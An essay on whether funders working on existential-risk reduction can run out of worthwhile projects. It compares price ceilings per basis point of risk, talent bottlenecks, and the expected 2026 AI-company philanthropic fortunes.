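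In practice, grant-makers don't lower their bar just because they have money to spend. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a grant-maker described years of looking for right-of-centre policy projects that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. His team had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but found only a few projects above its bar. Lowering the bar for these projects alone would have let the team spend more, but it would make sense only if the money had no better use elsewhere.

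A funder still has to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe and how much to trust a speculative estimate, and reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between $100 million and $150 million per basis point, so a funder that needs a number may as well pick a round one. But a funder should raise the amount it will pay from $100 million to $10 billion only if it believes it has already paid for everything cheaper.

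## When spending more would no longer be worthwhile

A funder that has already paid for everything cheaper may still have good reason to refuse an existential-risk project that costs $10 billion per basis point of risk reduction. It can use its budget and ranked list to choose the next project, but not to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere or in later years. Companies use a hurdle rate, a minimum return below which they won't invest, and *The EA movement has a lot of money* argues that charitable funds need one too. A fund that supports only one kind of project doesn't return unused donations, so if it keeps working down its list, it may end up funding projects that achieve very little.

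When Todd wrote "and so on for ever", he assumed that the budget alone sets the hurdle rate. Several other things might set it.

### The price of saving a life in global health

For a funder who cares only about people alive today, reducing extinction risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) amounts to saving 800,000 of 8 billion lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses GiveWell's 2021 estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If bed nets can save 800,000 people at that price, this funder should never pay more than $4 billion for a basis point.

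A fixed ceiling on the price also limits how much the funder can ever spend. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century comes to about 1,667 basis points. Eliminating all of that risk at the full $4 billion per basis point would cost about $6.7 trillion. A funder with $7 trillion would therefore have money left after paying for every existential-risk project it considers worthwhile. That is an overhang in the absolute sense, so worthwhile projects could run out in principle.

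The sum is about 145 times the $46.1 billion that Todd counted in 2021. But the price rises as a funder spends, so it would normally reach the ceiling long before the funder had spent that much. As an example, we can apply the supply formula to a funder with $50 billion. In this formula, a larger *a* means that the bar falls more slowly as money grows.

| Price of a basis point at the present bar | a | Budget at which the price reaches $4 billion | Risk averted by the extra money |
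|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.5 | $316 billion | 421 basis points |
| $100 million | 1 | $2 trillion | 1,844 basis points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | $100 billion | 25 basis points |
| $1 billion | 1 | $200 billion | 69 basis points |
| $1 billion | 2 | $800 billion | 300 basis points |

The 1,844 basis points in the second row are more than the total risk Ord estimates, so in that case returns would have to fall faster and the funder would reach the ceiling before spending $2 trillion. If Habryka and Cotton-Barratt were right that reducing risk by a basis point costs about $1 billion, and returns are logarithmic, four times the movement's 2021 money would be enough, and a group of very rich donors could have that much.

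The ceiling depends on when a catastrophe would happen. One late in the century would kill many people who aren't alive yet, and some of today's 8 billion would already have died of other causes. If half of them had, reducing the risk by a basis point would save 400,000 people alive today, and the ceiling would be $2 billion.

Spending on global health, by contrast, raises the ceiling, because a funder that keeps buying bed nets eventually runs out of places that need them and has to pay more than $5,000 to save a life. Cash transfers limit how far the ceiling can rise. If saving a life for $5,000 is about 8 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, then GiveDirectly's programme, which GiveWell now rates at 3 to 4 times the benchmark, does as much good per dollar as saving a life for $10,000 to $13,000. The ceiling would rise to between $8 billion and $11 billion per basis point and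 stay there for as long as poor households could use the cash.

Todd didn't discuss this kind of ceiling with Boyd. Todd would probably reply that the money would move to global health and lower the bar there, so donors would always have something useful to fund. This fits the ranking in his post, which covers every cause. The reply works for a donor who is free to give to any cause, but it also implies that such a donor could stop funding existential-risk reduction while some projects that would reduce the risk remain unfunded.

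### Cotra's $200 trillion

Ajeya Cotra's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (one ten-thousandth of that), is an estimate of what money could achieve if it went into research that speeds up the response to new pathogens. It isn't a statement of what Open Philanthropy would pay to save a world, so it shouldn't be read as a much higher ceiling on spending. Open Philanthropy had meant the estimate to be conservative, and Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

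Her number is therefore a lower limit on cost-effectiveness, and so an upper limit on price. A longtermist funder with a lot of money should be able to do at least this well.

For a funder who counts only people alive today, $20 billion per basis point comes to $25,000 per life, five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. That funder would stop before reaching Cotra's project. A funder who gives future generations a lot of weight would support it, and wouldn't need to accept anything less cost-effective until the project could use no more money. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at about 3%, or 300 basis points. Even if faster responses could remove all of that risk at $20 billion per basis point, the project could use no more than $6 trillion.

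### Other people, other animals

In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared existential-risk projects with other causes, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Under these assumptions, a project that averted more than 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, or one basis point per $670 million or so, was at least ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. A funder who only wanted to match the cost-effectiveness of bed nets could pay roughly ten times as much per basis point.

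The comparison also covered campaigns to free hens from cages, and those results depended on a hen's capacity for welfare relative to a human's. One version put the average at 0.29 of a human's capacity, assuming hens are sentient, and a more sceptical version put it between 0.01 and 0.04. In most of Rethink Priorities' scenarios, averting one basis point of existential risk per $1 billion produced about 117 years of healthy life per $1,000. Dividing 117 by the years an alternative produces per $1,000 gives the price, in billions of dollars per basis point, at which a funder should switch to that alternative.

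| Alternative use of the money | Healthy human years, or the equivalent, per $1,000 | Price of a basis point that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19 | About $6 billion |
| Cage-free campaigns, sceptical version | 73 | About $1.6 billion |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher version | 1,132 | About $100 million |

A funder who accepts the higher estimate for hens should stop at about $100 million per basis point, the price at which Zhang was comfortable funding projects. Two donors who agree on every fact about existential risk and disagree only about chickens may therefore differ on whether any worthwhile projects are left.

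This undermines Todd's claim that the cut-off is arbitrary, because each donor's cut-off follows from a view about who counts and by how much, and people can argue about those views. Todd could still reply, as he might about global health, that this only shows where donors' money should go next.

### How much of the world's income?

A funder who also counts future people can justify paying far more to reduce existential risk. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) ask how much could be spent on the far future before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Their minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Someone can accept this and still think the next dollar would do more good for people alive now once the world spent 2% of its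 income on those risks. Expansive longtermism holds, among other things, that the next dollar should probably still go to the far future even after more than 50% of world income had gone to it.

According to Greaves and Tarsney, the usual argument for longtermism supports only the minimal version. It compares the value of an extra dollar with the alternatives at today's level of spending, but does not cover how quickly that value falls as spending rises. Todd's "for ever" is true only if the value of an extra dollar stays above that of every alternative at every budget, which is an even stronger claim than the expansive version.

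One illustration of the problem is a world that can spend money on only two things, present consumption and existential-risk reduction, both with logarithmic returns. In this example, existential-risk work gets 0.001% of world income, or about $1 billion a year. An extra dollar spent on it does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to people who live on about $500 a year.

Under logarithmic returns, that advantage disappears once spending rises tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. Giving everyone $500 would take about 4% of world income. The two uses are therefore equally good when spending on them is in a ratio of 0.01 to 4, or 1 to 400. Dividing all of the world's income in that ratio would put slightly less than 0.25% toward reducing existential risk.

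If the starting advantage is 10,000 instead of 10, the same steps give a ratio of 10 to 4, and existential-risk reduction should get 71%. Greaves and Tarsney worked out these two cases, and the middle rows below use the same method.

| Present advantage over giving to the poorest | Best share of world income for existential risk | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% | $250 billion |
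| 100 times | 2.4% | $2.4 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 20% | $20 trillion |
| 10,000 times | 71% | $71 trillion |

Even the smallest of these is 250 times what the example world spends now, which seems to favour Todd, but the calculation assumes a planner who also shares out all the remaining income equally, so that nobody is very poor. A philanthropist can't do that, so some people would still be living on $500. If the advantage is 10 to 1, a philanthropist would therefore do better to switch to cash transfers once existential-risk spending reached $10 billion a year. If health charities are available at GiveWell's current bar, 6 times as good as raising poor people's consumption, the switch should come at about $1.7 billion a year. If the advantage starts at 10,000 to 1, the switch to cash wouldn't come until spending reached $10 trillion a year.

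Some longtermists seem to put the advantage at 10 to 1 or less and others at 10,000 to 1 or more, according to Greaves and Tarsney, who consider the whole range reasonable. Much of the disagreement is about how many lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. Published estimates of the years of life at stake range from about 10^16, if humanity stays on Earth for 1.6 million years, to 10^54, if it spreads through space.

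#### Are there enough ways to help the far future?

Greaves and Tarsney also consider how many kinds of project could pass a longtermist test. Besides direct work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, they look at indirect measures such as improving forecasting, preventing wars between great powers and bringing every country's health system up to international standards, which more than half of countries don't meet. They find the case for some of these highly plausible, and are fairly positive about settling space and saving money for future altruists. They are much less sure about trying to improve humanity's values or institutions, because huge numbers of people have been working on those for thousands of years and nobody knows how to make improvements last.

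A longer list of projects delays the point when worthwhile ones run out, but other people may already be paying for the added projects. In one future that Greaves and Tarsney describe, spending on narrow safety work soon brings diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to protect the long-term future are good government, a healthy economy and an educated public. They think this is somewhat more likely than a bleak future in which most people work on preventing extinction and live on rice and beans, because people would burn out or rebel well before that happened.

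In a society like the first, it would be hard to tell whether existential-risk projects had run out, because longtermist funders and everyone else would all be paying for schools.

### Thorstad's case for a lower ceiling

The larger ratios depend on a very long future, which humanity may not get. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, uses a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, the expected total value is v/r, including the present century. With a risk of 20% per century, that is the value of only five centuries.

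Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the project is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing all of this century's existential risk is worth one century of human life, no matter how high the risk was. Removing one basis point of risk (0.01 percentage points) is worth less in a more dangerous world, because humanity would probably die of something else soon afterwards.

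Thorstad doesn't put a price on this, but the calculation is simple. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, a century contains a trillion years of life. At 20% risk, removing one basis point of risk is worth 0.0001 × 5 trillion, or 500 million years of life. Thorstad takes $100 per year of life as a rough benchmark for the best work in global health. At that rate, a funder should pay at most $50 billion per basis point, and at most $100 trillion to remove the entire 20%.

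If existential risk stays high, assuming that later centuries will be more valuable adds only a little to the value of reducing it. Suppose the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first, and the rest follow the same pattern. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If the risk is 0.02% per century, the same proportional cut is worth 500 times the present century.

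Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Many of them believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which new technologies make extinction unusually likely, and that risk will become very low if people survive it. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity about 1,000 more centuries on average, instead of the five it could expect if risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak.

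The number of future people matters too. Thorstad describes demographic projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, in which birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman and the population keeps shrinking. In those projections, no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born, even if nothing kills humanity early. At 30 billion, reducing the risk by a basis point would save 3 million future lives as well as the 800,000 present ones.

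| Assumption | What a basis point saves | Ceiling price |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 800,000 lives | $4 billion |
| 30 billion more people will be born | 3.8 million lives | $19 billion |
| 10 billion people in every century, 20% risk per century | 500 million years of life | $50 billion |
| The same, but risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 100 billion years of life | $10 trillion |

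With a ceiling of $10 trillion per basis point, no real funder could run out of worthwhile projects, because a single basis point at that price would cost about a tenth of the world's yearly income. With the other three ceilings, a funder would eventually stop. Whether Todd is right in practice may therefore depend less on economics than on whether the world becomes much safer after this century.

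One of Thorstad's examples would already fail the benchmark of $100 per year of life. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Depending on their assumptions, saving a year of life would cost between 12.5 cents and $1,600. Thorstad instead assumed that other dangers bring humanity's total risk to 20% per century, and that the spending would reduce risk only in this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most optimistic model, which had put the cost at no more than $5 per year of life, then gave $250 to $1,000. The same spending costs $125 billion to $500 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

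Todd would probably point out that even the $4 billion ceiling is well above what most people in 2021 thought the next basis point would cost. He could accept everything Thorstad says about the value of the future and still advise today's donors to keep giving. That seems right, but it only supports a claim about present budgets, and he told Boyd that there can never be an overhang.

### What governments should pay

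Governments normally value a life at much more than $5,000, because they are buying safety for their own citizens, not looking for the cheapest life to save anywhere in the world. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even if future generations don't matter.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. The average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

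According to *Saying an old thing in a new way*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $32 billion a year would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the decade by 0.5 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, the spending would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.28 percentage points. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, that is worth $28,000 per person, or about $9 trillion for the whole country, against a cost of $320 billion over ten years. The benefit would still exceed the cost if the spending reduced the risk by only a tenth as much.

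A government can also use a cost-benefit test to decide when to stop spending. At Jones's $330 billion per basis point, removing all of Ord's 1,667 basis points would be worth $550 trillion to the United States, which is many times its annual income and more than it could pay. Similarly, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death if they don't have it. The price a country is willing to pay per basis point therefore has to fall as the total bill grows. This makes Jones's result in terms of national income more useful. His minimum of 1% a year in most scenarios is around $300 billion for the United States, over six times the effective altruism movement's total funds in 2021.

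Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this test partly because the longtermist argument has no good stopping point. They say it "overshoots" because, if the loss of future generations is bad enough, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept that. Todd's series of ever smaller yields has no good stopping point either, but he takes this as a reason to think that money is always useful.

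If governments adopted Shulman and Thornley's standard, private funders would have fewer projects left to support. Shulman and Thornley believe that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The projects left for longtermists would mainly be ones that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a disaster. Todd might reply that donors could fund those, or pay for campaigns to persuade governments. They could, but if Shulman and Thornley are right, donors would then avert only a little more risk, probably at a much higher price.

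### Saving the money for better grants

A funder can also turn down a project because it expects to find a better one later. Let b be the good done per dollar by a grant today, and b_t the good done by the last dollar it expects to spend in t years. If investments return i a year, and there is a probability s that the money will still be there and of use, the funder should make today's grant only if

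b > s × (1 + i)^t × b_t.

Suppose the funder has $100 million, earns 5% a year after inflation, and expects its bar in ten years to be one basis point per $200 million. The money would grow to $163 million and avert about 0.81 basis points. If there is a one-in-five chance that something goes wrong and the money averts nothing, the expected reduction is 0.65 basis points. The funder should then pay no more than about $153 million per basis point today, however much money it has.

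When many funders wait, they have more to spend later and end up funding less valuable projects. So funders who expect better opportunities later should usually save only some of their money. With logarithmic returns, a funder with $10 billion that expects later projects to be three times as good as present ones should spend $2.5 billion now and save the rest. If there is a 50% chance that it won't be able to use the savings, it should spend $4 billion now.

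Greaves and Tarsney think it very plausible that altruists as a whole save too little for the distant future. They cite an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that most philanthropists prefer earlier results to later ones, so someone who doesn't share that preference can do more good by saving. The returns from investing can also outpace the decline in what a dollar achieves as the world gets richer.

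Saving the money has risks. Future people may need less help, a government might seize the fund, or its later managers might spend it badly. Greaves and Tarsney accept that all three risks are real and reduce the best amount to save, but they think that amount is still above zero.

Existential risk gives funders further reasons to spend soon. Money in the bank can't prevent a catastrophe next year, which would destroy the fund and everyone it was meant to help. Research started now also has longer to influence how people build a dangerous technology. If the time of perils lasts only a few decades, a fund that waits a century will miss it. Thorstad's constant risk strengthens the case for waiting, because the next century would have about as much danger to reduce as this one, though humanity would have to survive until then.

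Funders plan their spending over very different periods. The Long-Term Future Fund says that it spreads donations over months, while Open Philanthropy plans over decades and the Patient Philanthropy Fund over centuries. A project could therefore meet one funder's bar but not another's, even if both agreed on what it would achieve this year.

Todd defines the bar by ranking decades of opportunities together, so his definition already accounts for saving. On this definition, unspent money in 2022 isn't evidence of an overhang, since donors are holding it for projects they expect to appear later. Saving can explain why a funder rejects useful projects today, but we can't infer from it whether useful projects will eventually run out, because the funder may be wrong about what will turn up.

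### Projects that make things worse

The weakest standard a funder could adopt is to refuse only projects it expects to do harm. The Long-Term Future Fund would turn down such projects at any budget. In Todd's numbers, the value of additional spending approaches zero but never reaches it, so on his assumptions a funder using this standard would never stop spending.

Work meant to reduce existential risk can also increase it. Scientists who want to prepare for pandemics sometimes modify pathogens to make them spread more easily or resist treatment, and Shulman and Thornley note that pathogens have repeatedly escaped from laboratories. Each new laboratory doing defensive research adds a place where an escape could happen. Companies and countries racing to develop AI already have reasons to cut corners. A safety technique that makes a system more reliable could also make it more profitable,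 which might speed up the race.

It can even be unclear whether a broad change would raise or lower existential risk. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster economic growth would reduce the risk by shortening the time of perils, the period when it is unusually high. Greaves and Tarsney reply that if human values improve over time, faster growth could bring powerful AI sooner, when people's values are worse. They don't think anybody knows which effect is larger.

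Individual grantees can do damage too. Zhang said that when he judged applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, signs of deceitfulness or reckless action on their own initiative would count against them.

These dangers don't necessarily shrink as projects get less useful. A mediocre laboratory can leak a virus at least as easily as an excellent one. Suppose each of Todd's projects does the good he described but also causes expected harm worth 0.05 utils per dollar.

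| Good per dollar | Expected harm per dollar | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | -0.04 |

The harm barely affects the best projects, but the list of worthwhile projects ends after three steps. If the harm stays the same while the benefits keep shrinking, every project past some point will be worse than doing nothing, however small the harm is.

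Rethink Priorities allowed for harm in all of its scenarios. Two of them differ only in the chance that a project's effect, if it has one, is good. The project averted an expected 7.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion when that chance was 90%, and 3.5 when it was 55%. Both figures are positive because Rethink Priorities assumed that a harmful project would add at most 60% as much risk as a successful one would remove. If a harmful project instead added more than about 1.2 times as much risk as a successful one removed, the project in the 55% scenario would increase risk on average.

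Funders rarely know these probabilities well. This may not matter for an outstanding project, which would still be worth funding even if the estimate were far too high. Near the bottom of the list, a small error can make a slightly harmful project look slightly beneficial, so a funder that funds a hundred such projects doesn't know whether it has made the world safer.

Todd might answer that there will always be something safe to buy. Shulman and Thornley mention better protective equipment and training in laboratory safety, which seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Todd is probably right that a careful funder could find projects like these for a long time. But protective equipment doesn't reduce the risk from nuclear weapons or AI, and once everyone who might need a good mask has one, buying more averts no risk.

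## Why money can go unspent when people are scarce

A funder can have money and a long list of useful projects but nobody to run them. This is an overhang in Cotton-Barratt's matching sense. The effect of another dollar depends on whether more money or more able people are flowing into the field.

### When money is short and when people are

Suppose 200 people can lead a project in some field, and each costs $150,000 a year to employ. Together they can use $30 million a year. The number of projects is then the number of leaders or the number the budget can pay for, whichever is smaller.

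| Budget for the year | Projects running | Money left over | Effect of another $1.5 million | Effect of ten more leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 100 | None | Ten more projects | A better choice of leaders, but no more projects |
| $60 million | 200 | $30 million | No more projects | Ten more projects |

With $15 million, the field has a labour overhang. More money easily increases the number of people working, but Cotton-Barratt expected output to grow by a smaller proportion than headcount, because the best people would probably have found funding anyway. With $60 million, the field has a funding overhang. Half the budget goes unspent, although nobody thinks the money is worthless or that useful projects have run out. A new leader with a good project can get funding without taking it from anyone else, but new money mostly goes into savings, other fields or higher salaries.

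When the flows of money and people are roughly equal, more of either helps. Extra money can support reasonable candidates who would otherwise narrowly miss out, or attract people from other fields. Extra people displace weaker candidates and may push wages down, so the same budget buys more work.

In July 2022, Cotton-Barratt thought that direct longtermist work had been in a funding overhang for about three years, even as the bar for funding rose and fell. He expected the overhang to last a while, though probably not indefinitely. FTX collapsed four months later, and the overhang ended quickly, at least for small grants. By the following summer, the Long-Term Future Fund was rejecting applications that would have passed its old threshold.

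### What a dollar is worth now and overall

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes the immediate value of money from its value all things considered. In the example, adding $150,000 to a $60 million budget starts no additional project this year, so the extra money has no immediate value.

Now suppose that donors give $60 million every year and that the number of leaders grows by 20% a year. After four years the donors have saved about $79 million. In the fifth year the leaders need $62 million, slightly more than donors give, and the savings begin to shrink. If the savings earn no interest, they run out in the eighth year. The additional $150,000 then pays for a project that would otherwise have gone unfunded, so the money's overall value is the value of that project, minus whatever value is lost to the delay.

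If the number of leaders never grew and nobody found another use for the extra money, it would stay in the bank forever and its overall value would be zero. Anyone who says that extra money is still valuable during an overhang is therefore predicting that people will become less scarce or that the money can be used elsewhere.

The overhang can also end while donors still have large savings. Once there are enough good projects to use all the money, donors have to choose between funding a project this year and keeping the money for a later one. Cotton-Barratt also mentioned the opposite case, in which a charity should borrow because money is very valuable now but will be worth much less later.

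He thought small donors could still help during an overhang. If they pay for something a large funder would have supported, the large funder keeps that money for later. A donor who knows a project firsthand can also save the large funder the work of investigating it, or support one the large funder would have missed.

### Who counts as able?

The example assumes that exactly 200 people can lead projects. Max Clarke objected in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post that the movement has an overhang only relative to an implicit "quality line" at which organisations will hire. Finding more people reduces the overhang only if they are above that line. Cotton-Barratt agreed, adding that where someone falls depends a lot on how well they know the field and whether they find the right role, not only on innate ability. He didn't think this changed the concept.

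The size of the overhang, the money left unspent, depends on where a funder sets its hiring standard. Suppose a funder with $60 million has $30 million left after employing everyone who meets the standard, and another 200 people fall just short of it. By lowering the standard slightly, the funder could employ all 200 and have nothing left over. If only 20 people were that close, the same change would use $3 million and leave $27 million.

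Todd's phrase "less funding constrained" describes the same situation as a matter of degree. Todd thought it even better to add what the field was short of, which here is project leaders. Cotton-Barratt thought the question of whether lack of money was holding back good work was still somewhat binary, with a fairly large grey area in the middle. He also worried that people would take "not funding constrained" to mean that extra money doesn't help.

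Todd's argument that the cut-off is arbitrary only partly applies to an overhang in the matching sense. At organisations' current hiring standards, we can find out whether another $1 million would produce more work. We could look for good applicants turned away for lack of money, and for funded jobs that nobody suitable has taken. Neither requires judging which projects would be worthwhile if budgets were much larger.

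But whether $30 million is "left over" depends on the funder's standard, and the funder needs a reason for that standard. It might think that weaker leaders would take up too much of the stronger ones' time, or that better leaders will be available in three years. Unless it has such a reason, Todd can fairly ask why it doesn't lower the standard. A funder with such a reason is saving the money for a better use, which Todd's ranking of opportunities over several decades allows.

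In the supply formula, *a* is small when people are scarce, because even a much lower bar brings in only a little more work. So Todd and Cotton-Barratt could agree that a field's next $30 million would achieve little this year, though Todd would call this a steep fall in the bar and Cotton-Barratt an overhang.

### The AI fortunes of 2026

The money that might create another overhang is mostly in shares of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion.

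Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press, in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the founders' pledges at $112 billion. The company's prospectus supports that figure, listing about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, 80% of those shares are worth $113 billion.

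The table shows the largest sums. The middle two rows use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64.

| Source of money | Value | When it could become spendable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at the IPO price | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $70 billion | Mostly spring 2027 |
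| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI has delayed its IPO |

Some of this money may not reach charities. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns and has endowed with 5% of its own shares. The employees' figure is a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes adjusted for the lower share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge.

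Some Anthropic employees already have cash, because the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Nobody has published how much of the proceeds went to existential-risk projects. Many employees also give through donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay out any particular amount each year.

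Anthropic's own spending so far has gone mostly to causes other than existential risk. It has promised $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. Another $200 million is for work on how AI affects jobs. The spending closest to existential risk is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, not charity.

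OpenAI set up the OpenAI Foundation as a separate nonprofit when it restructured its business in 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on a tax filing that put the foundation's stake at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of the stake, although the restructuring had only just been completed. The stake has probably grown since then. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued the company 47% higher in November than in March. But a higher valuation doesn't give the foundation cash, and its priorities include disease research as well as reducing the harms of AI.

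Hundreds of billions of dollars remained unspent in early December 2026, but we can't conclude from this that there were too few people to use the money. Most of the Anthropic shareholders couldn't yet sell, and many donors hadn't decided what to support. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, partly because they are busy. An overhang in Cotton-Barratt's sense requires money that donors are ready to spend on good projects, and most of these fortunes aren't ready to be spent that way yet.

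#### Money that some projects can't take

Even when money is available, a group may refuse it, or donors may not want to fund that group. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, would get little money from people who own Anthropic shares.

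Commenters on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about the expected windfall, discussed this conflict of interest. One suggested that many organisations should limit the share of their budget that comes from donors with large stakes in AI companies, and that those working on the most sensitive questions should refuse major gifts from these donors. If organisations did this, some capable teams could be short of money while the donors still had plenty to give.

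Cotton-Barratt wrote that one area, such as hiring AI alignment researchers into well-run organisations, might have a funding overhang while another useful area could still absorb a lot of money. A total for "AI safety" can therefore hide a surplus in technical research and a shortage in campaigning.

### Chuzeville's scenario

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) tried to estimate how much of the new wealth AI safety could use. He started from gross assets of $310.7 billion, then allowed for how much owners could sell, how much they would give away each year, and what share would go to AI safety in a strict sense. His annual figures include only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. He called the result a scenario, not a forecast.

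| Year | Money available for AI safety | What the field could use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion (actual funding) | |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | $6.84 billion | At least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

In this scenario, funding jumps almost seventeenfold between 2027 and 2028, when both sources become easier to sell, and then stays flat. The field's ability to use the money grows more slowly. From 2028 to 2032, about $20 billion more becomes available than the field can use. Funders would have to hold that money, release it in stages or spend it on building the field's capacity.

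The jump depends on two events whose dates could easily change. The lock-up on the founders' shares should end by November 2027, which fits the scenario, but OpenAI's delay makes its half of the money less certain. Chuzeville valued the founders' pool at $78.3 billion in July. Raising that value to $112 billion, with nothing else changed, would increase the annual total from $6.84 billion to about $8.4 billion. A fall in AI share prices could reduce both sources at once.

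#### Does the limit assume its own answer?

Chuzeville described the $0.92 billion as "responsible deployment". The figure reflects how many capable people the field would have and a judgement about what counts as using money well, which is the cut-off Todd called arbitrary. It isn't a physical limit, since a careless donor could spend $6.84 billion in a year on inflated salaries or poor research. The $20 billion backlog can't be evidence against Todd, because it exists only if we have already accepted a standard that makes funders stop at $0.92 billion.

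The size of the backlog depends heavily on the standard funders apply. If capacity grows at a constant rate between Chuzeville's figures for 2028 and 2035, the backlog by the end of 2032 is about $22 billion, close to his total. With twice as much capacity in each year, it falls to about $13 billion. If funders accepted 7.4 times as much work in 2028 as he allowed, there would be no backlog.

Suppose that $0.92 billion pays for everything available at up to $100 million per basis point of existential risk. Under the supply formula, to spend $6.84 billion in the same year, funders would have to pay up to about $270 million per basis point if *a* is 2, $740 million if it is 1, and $5.5 billion if it is 0.5. A donor who counts only people alive today would do better to buy bed nets once the price passes $4 billion, so this donor has a good reason to stop early if people are scarce enough to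 make *a* as low as 0.5.

Donors who care about future generations also have a reason to wait, because Chuzeville expects the field to be able to spend the surplus later. He estimates that in 2035 alone, it could use $8 billion more than it receives, enough to use up 40% of the surplus.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast the field grows. Between 2028 and 2035, capacity in the scenario rises by about 49% a year. Todd estimated in 2021 that the number of people in effective altruism was growing by 10 to 20% a year. If capacity grew by 20% a year from 2028, the field wouldn't be able to use $6.84 billion a year until 2039, and the backlog would reach about $46 billion. Capacity in dollars can grow faster than the number of people, since each person may come to use more money, but 49% a year for seven years would still be remarkable.

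Charities can also prepare to spend more before the money arrives. GiveDirectly needs few experts to send people cash, but its recipients must have mobile phones, which it supplies for about $15 each. According to KSL, the charity raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, so that it could grow quickly if donations arrived. An AI safety organisation can train managers or expand its office before a windfall. But training experienced researchers takes much longer than supplying phones. An organisation that expands for money that never comes may also have to dismiss the people it hired, as some did after FTX failed.

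### Can money buy more work?

Less money would go unspent if funders could turn it into useful work without finding more of the same scarce people. They could raise pay, offer prizes, or buy computing power for AI systems that do some of the research.

#### Higher pay

In the example of the 200 leaders, if the funder spends its whole $60 million by raising everyone's pay, the result depends on how many more people the higher pay attracts.

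| Extra leaders for each 1% rise in pay | Pay per leader | Leaders employed | Cost of each extra leader |
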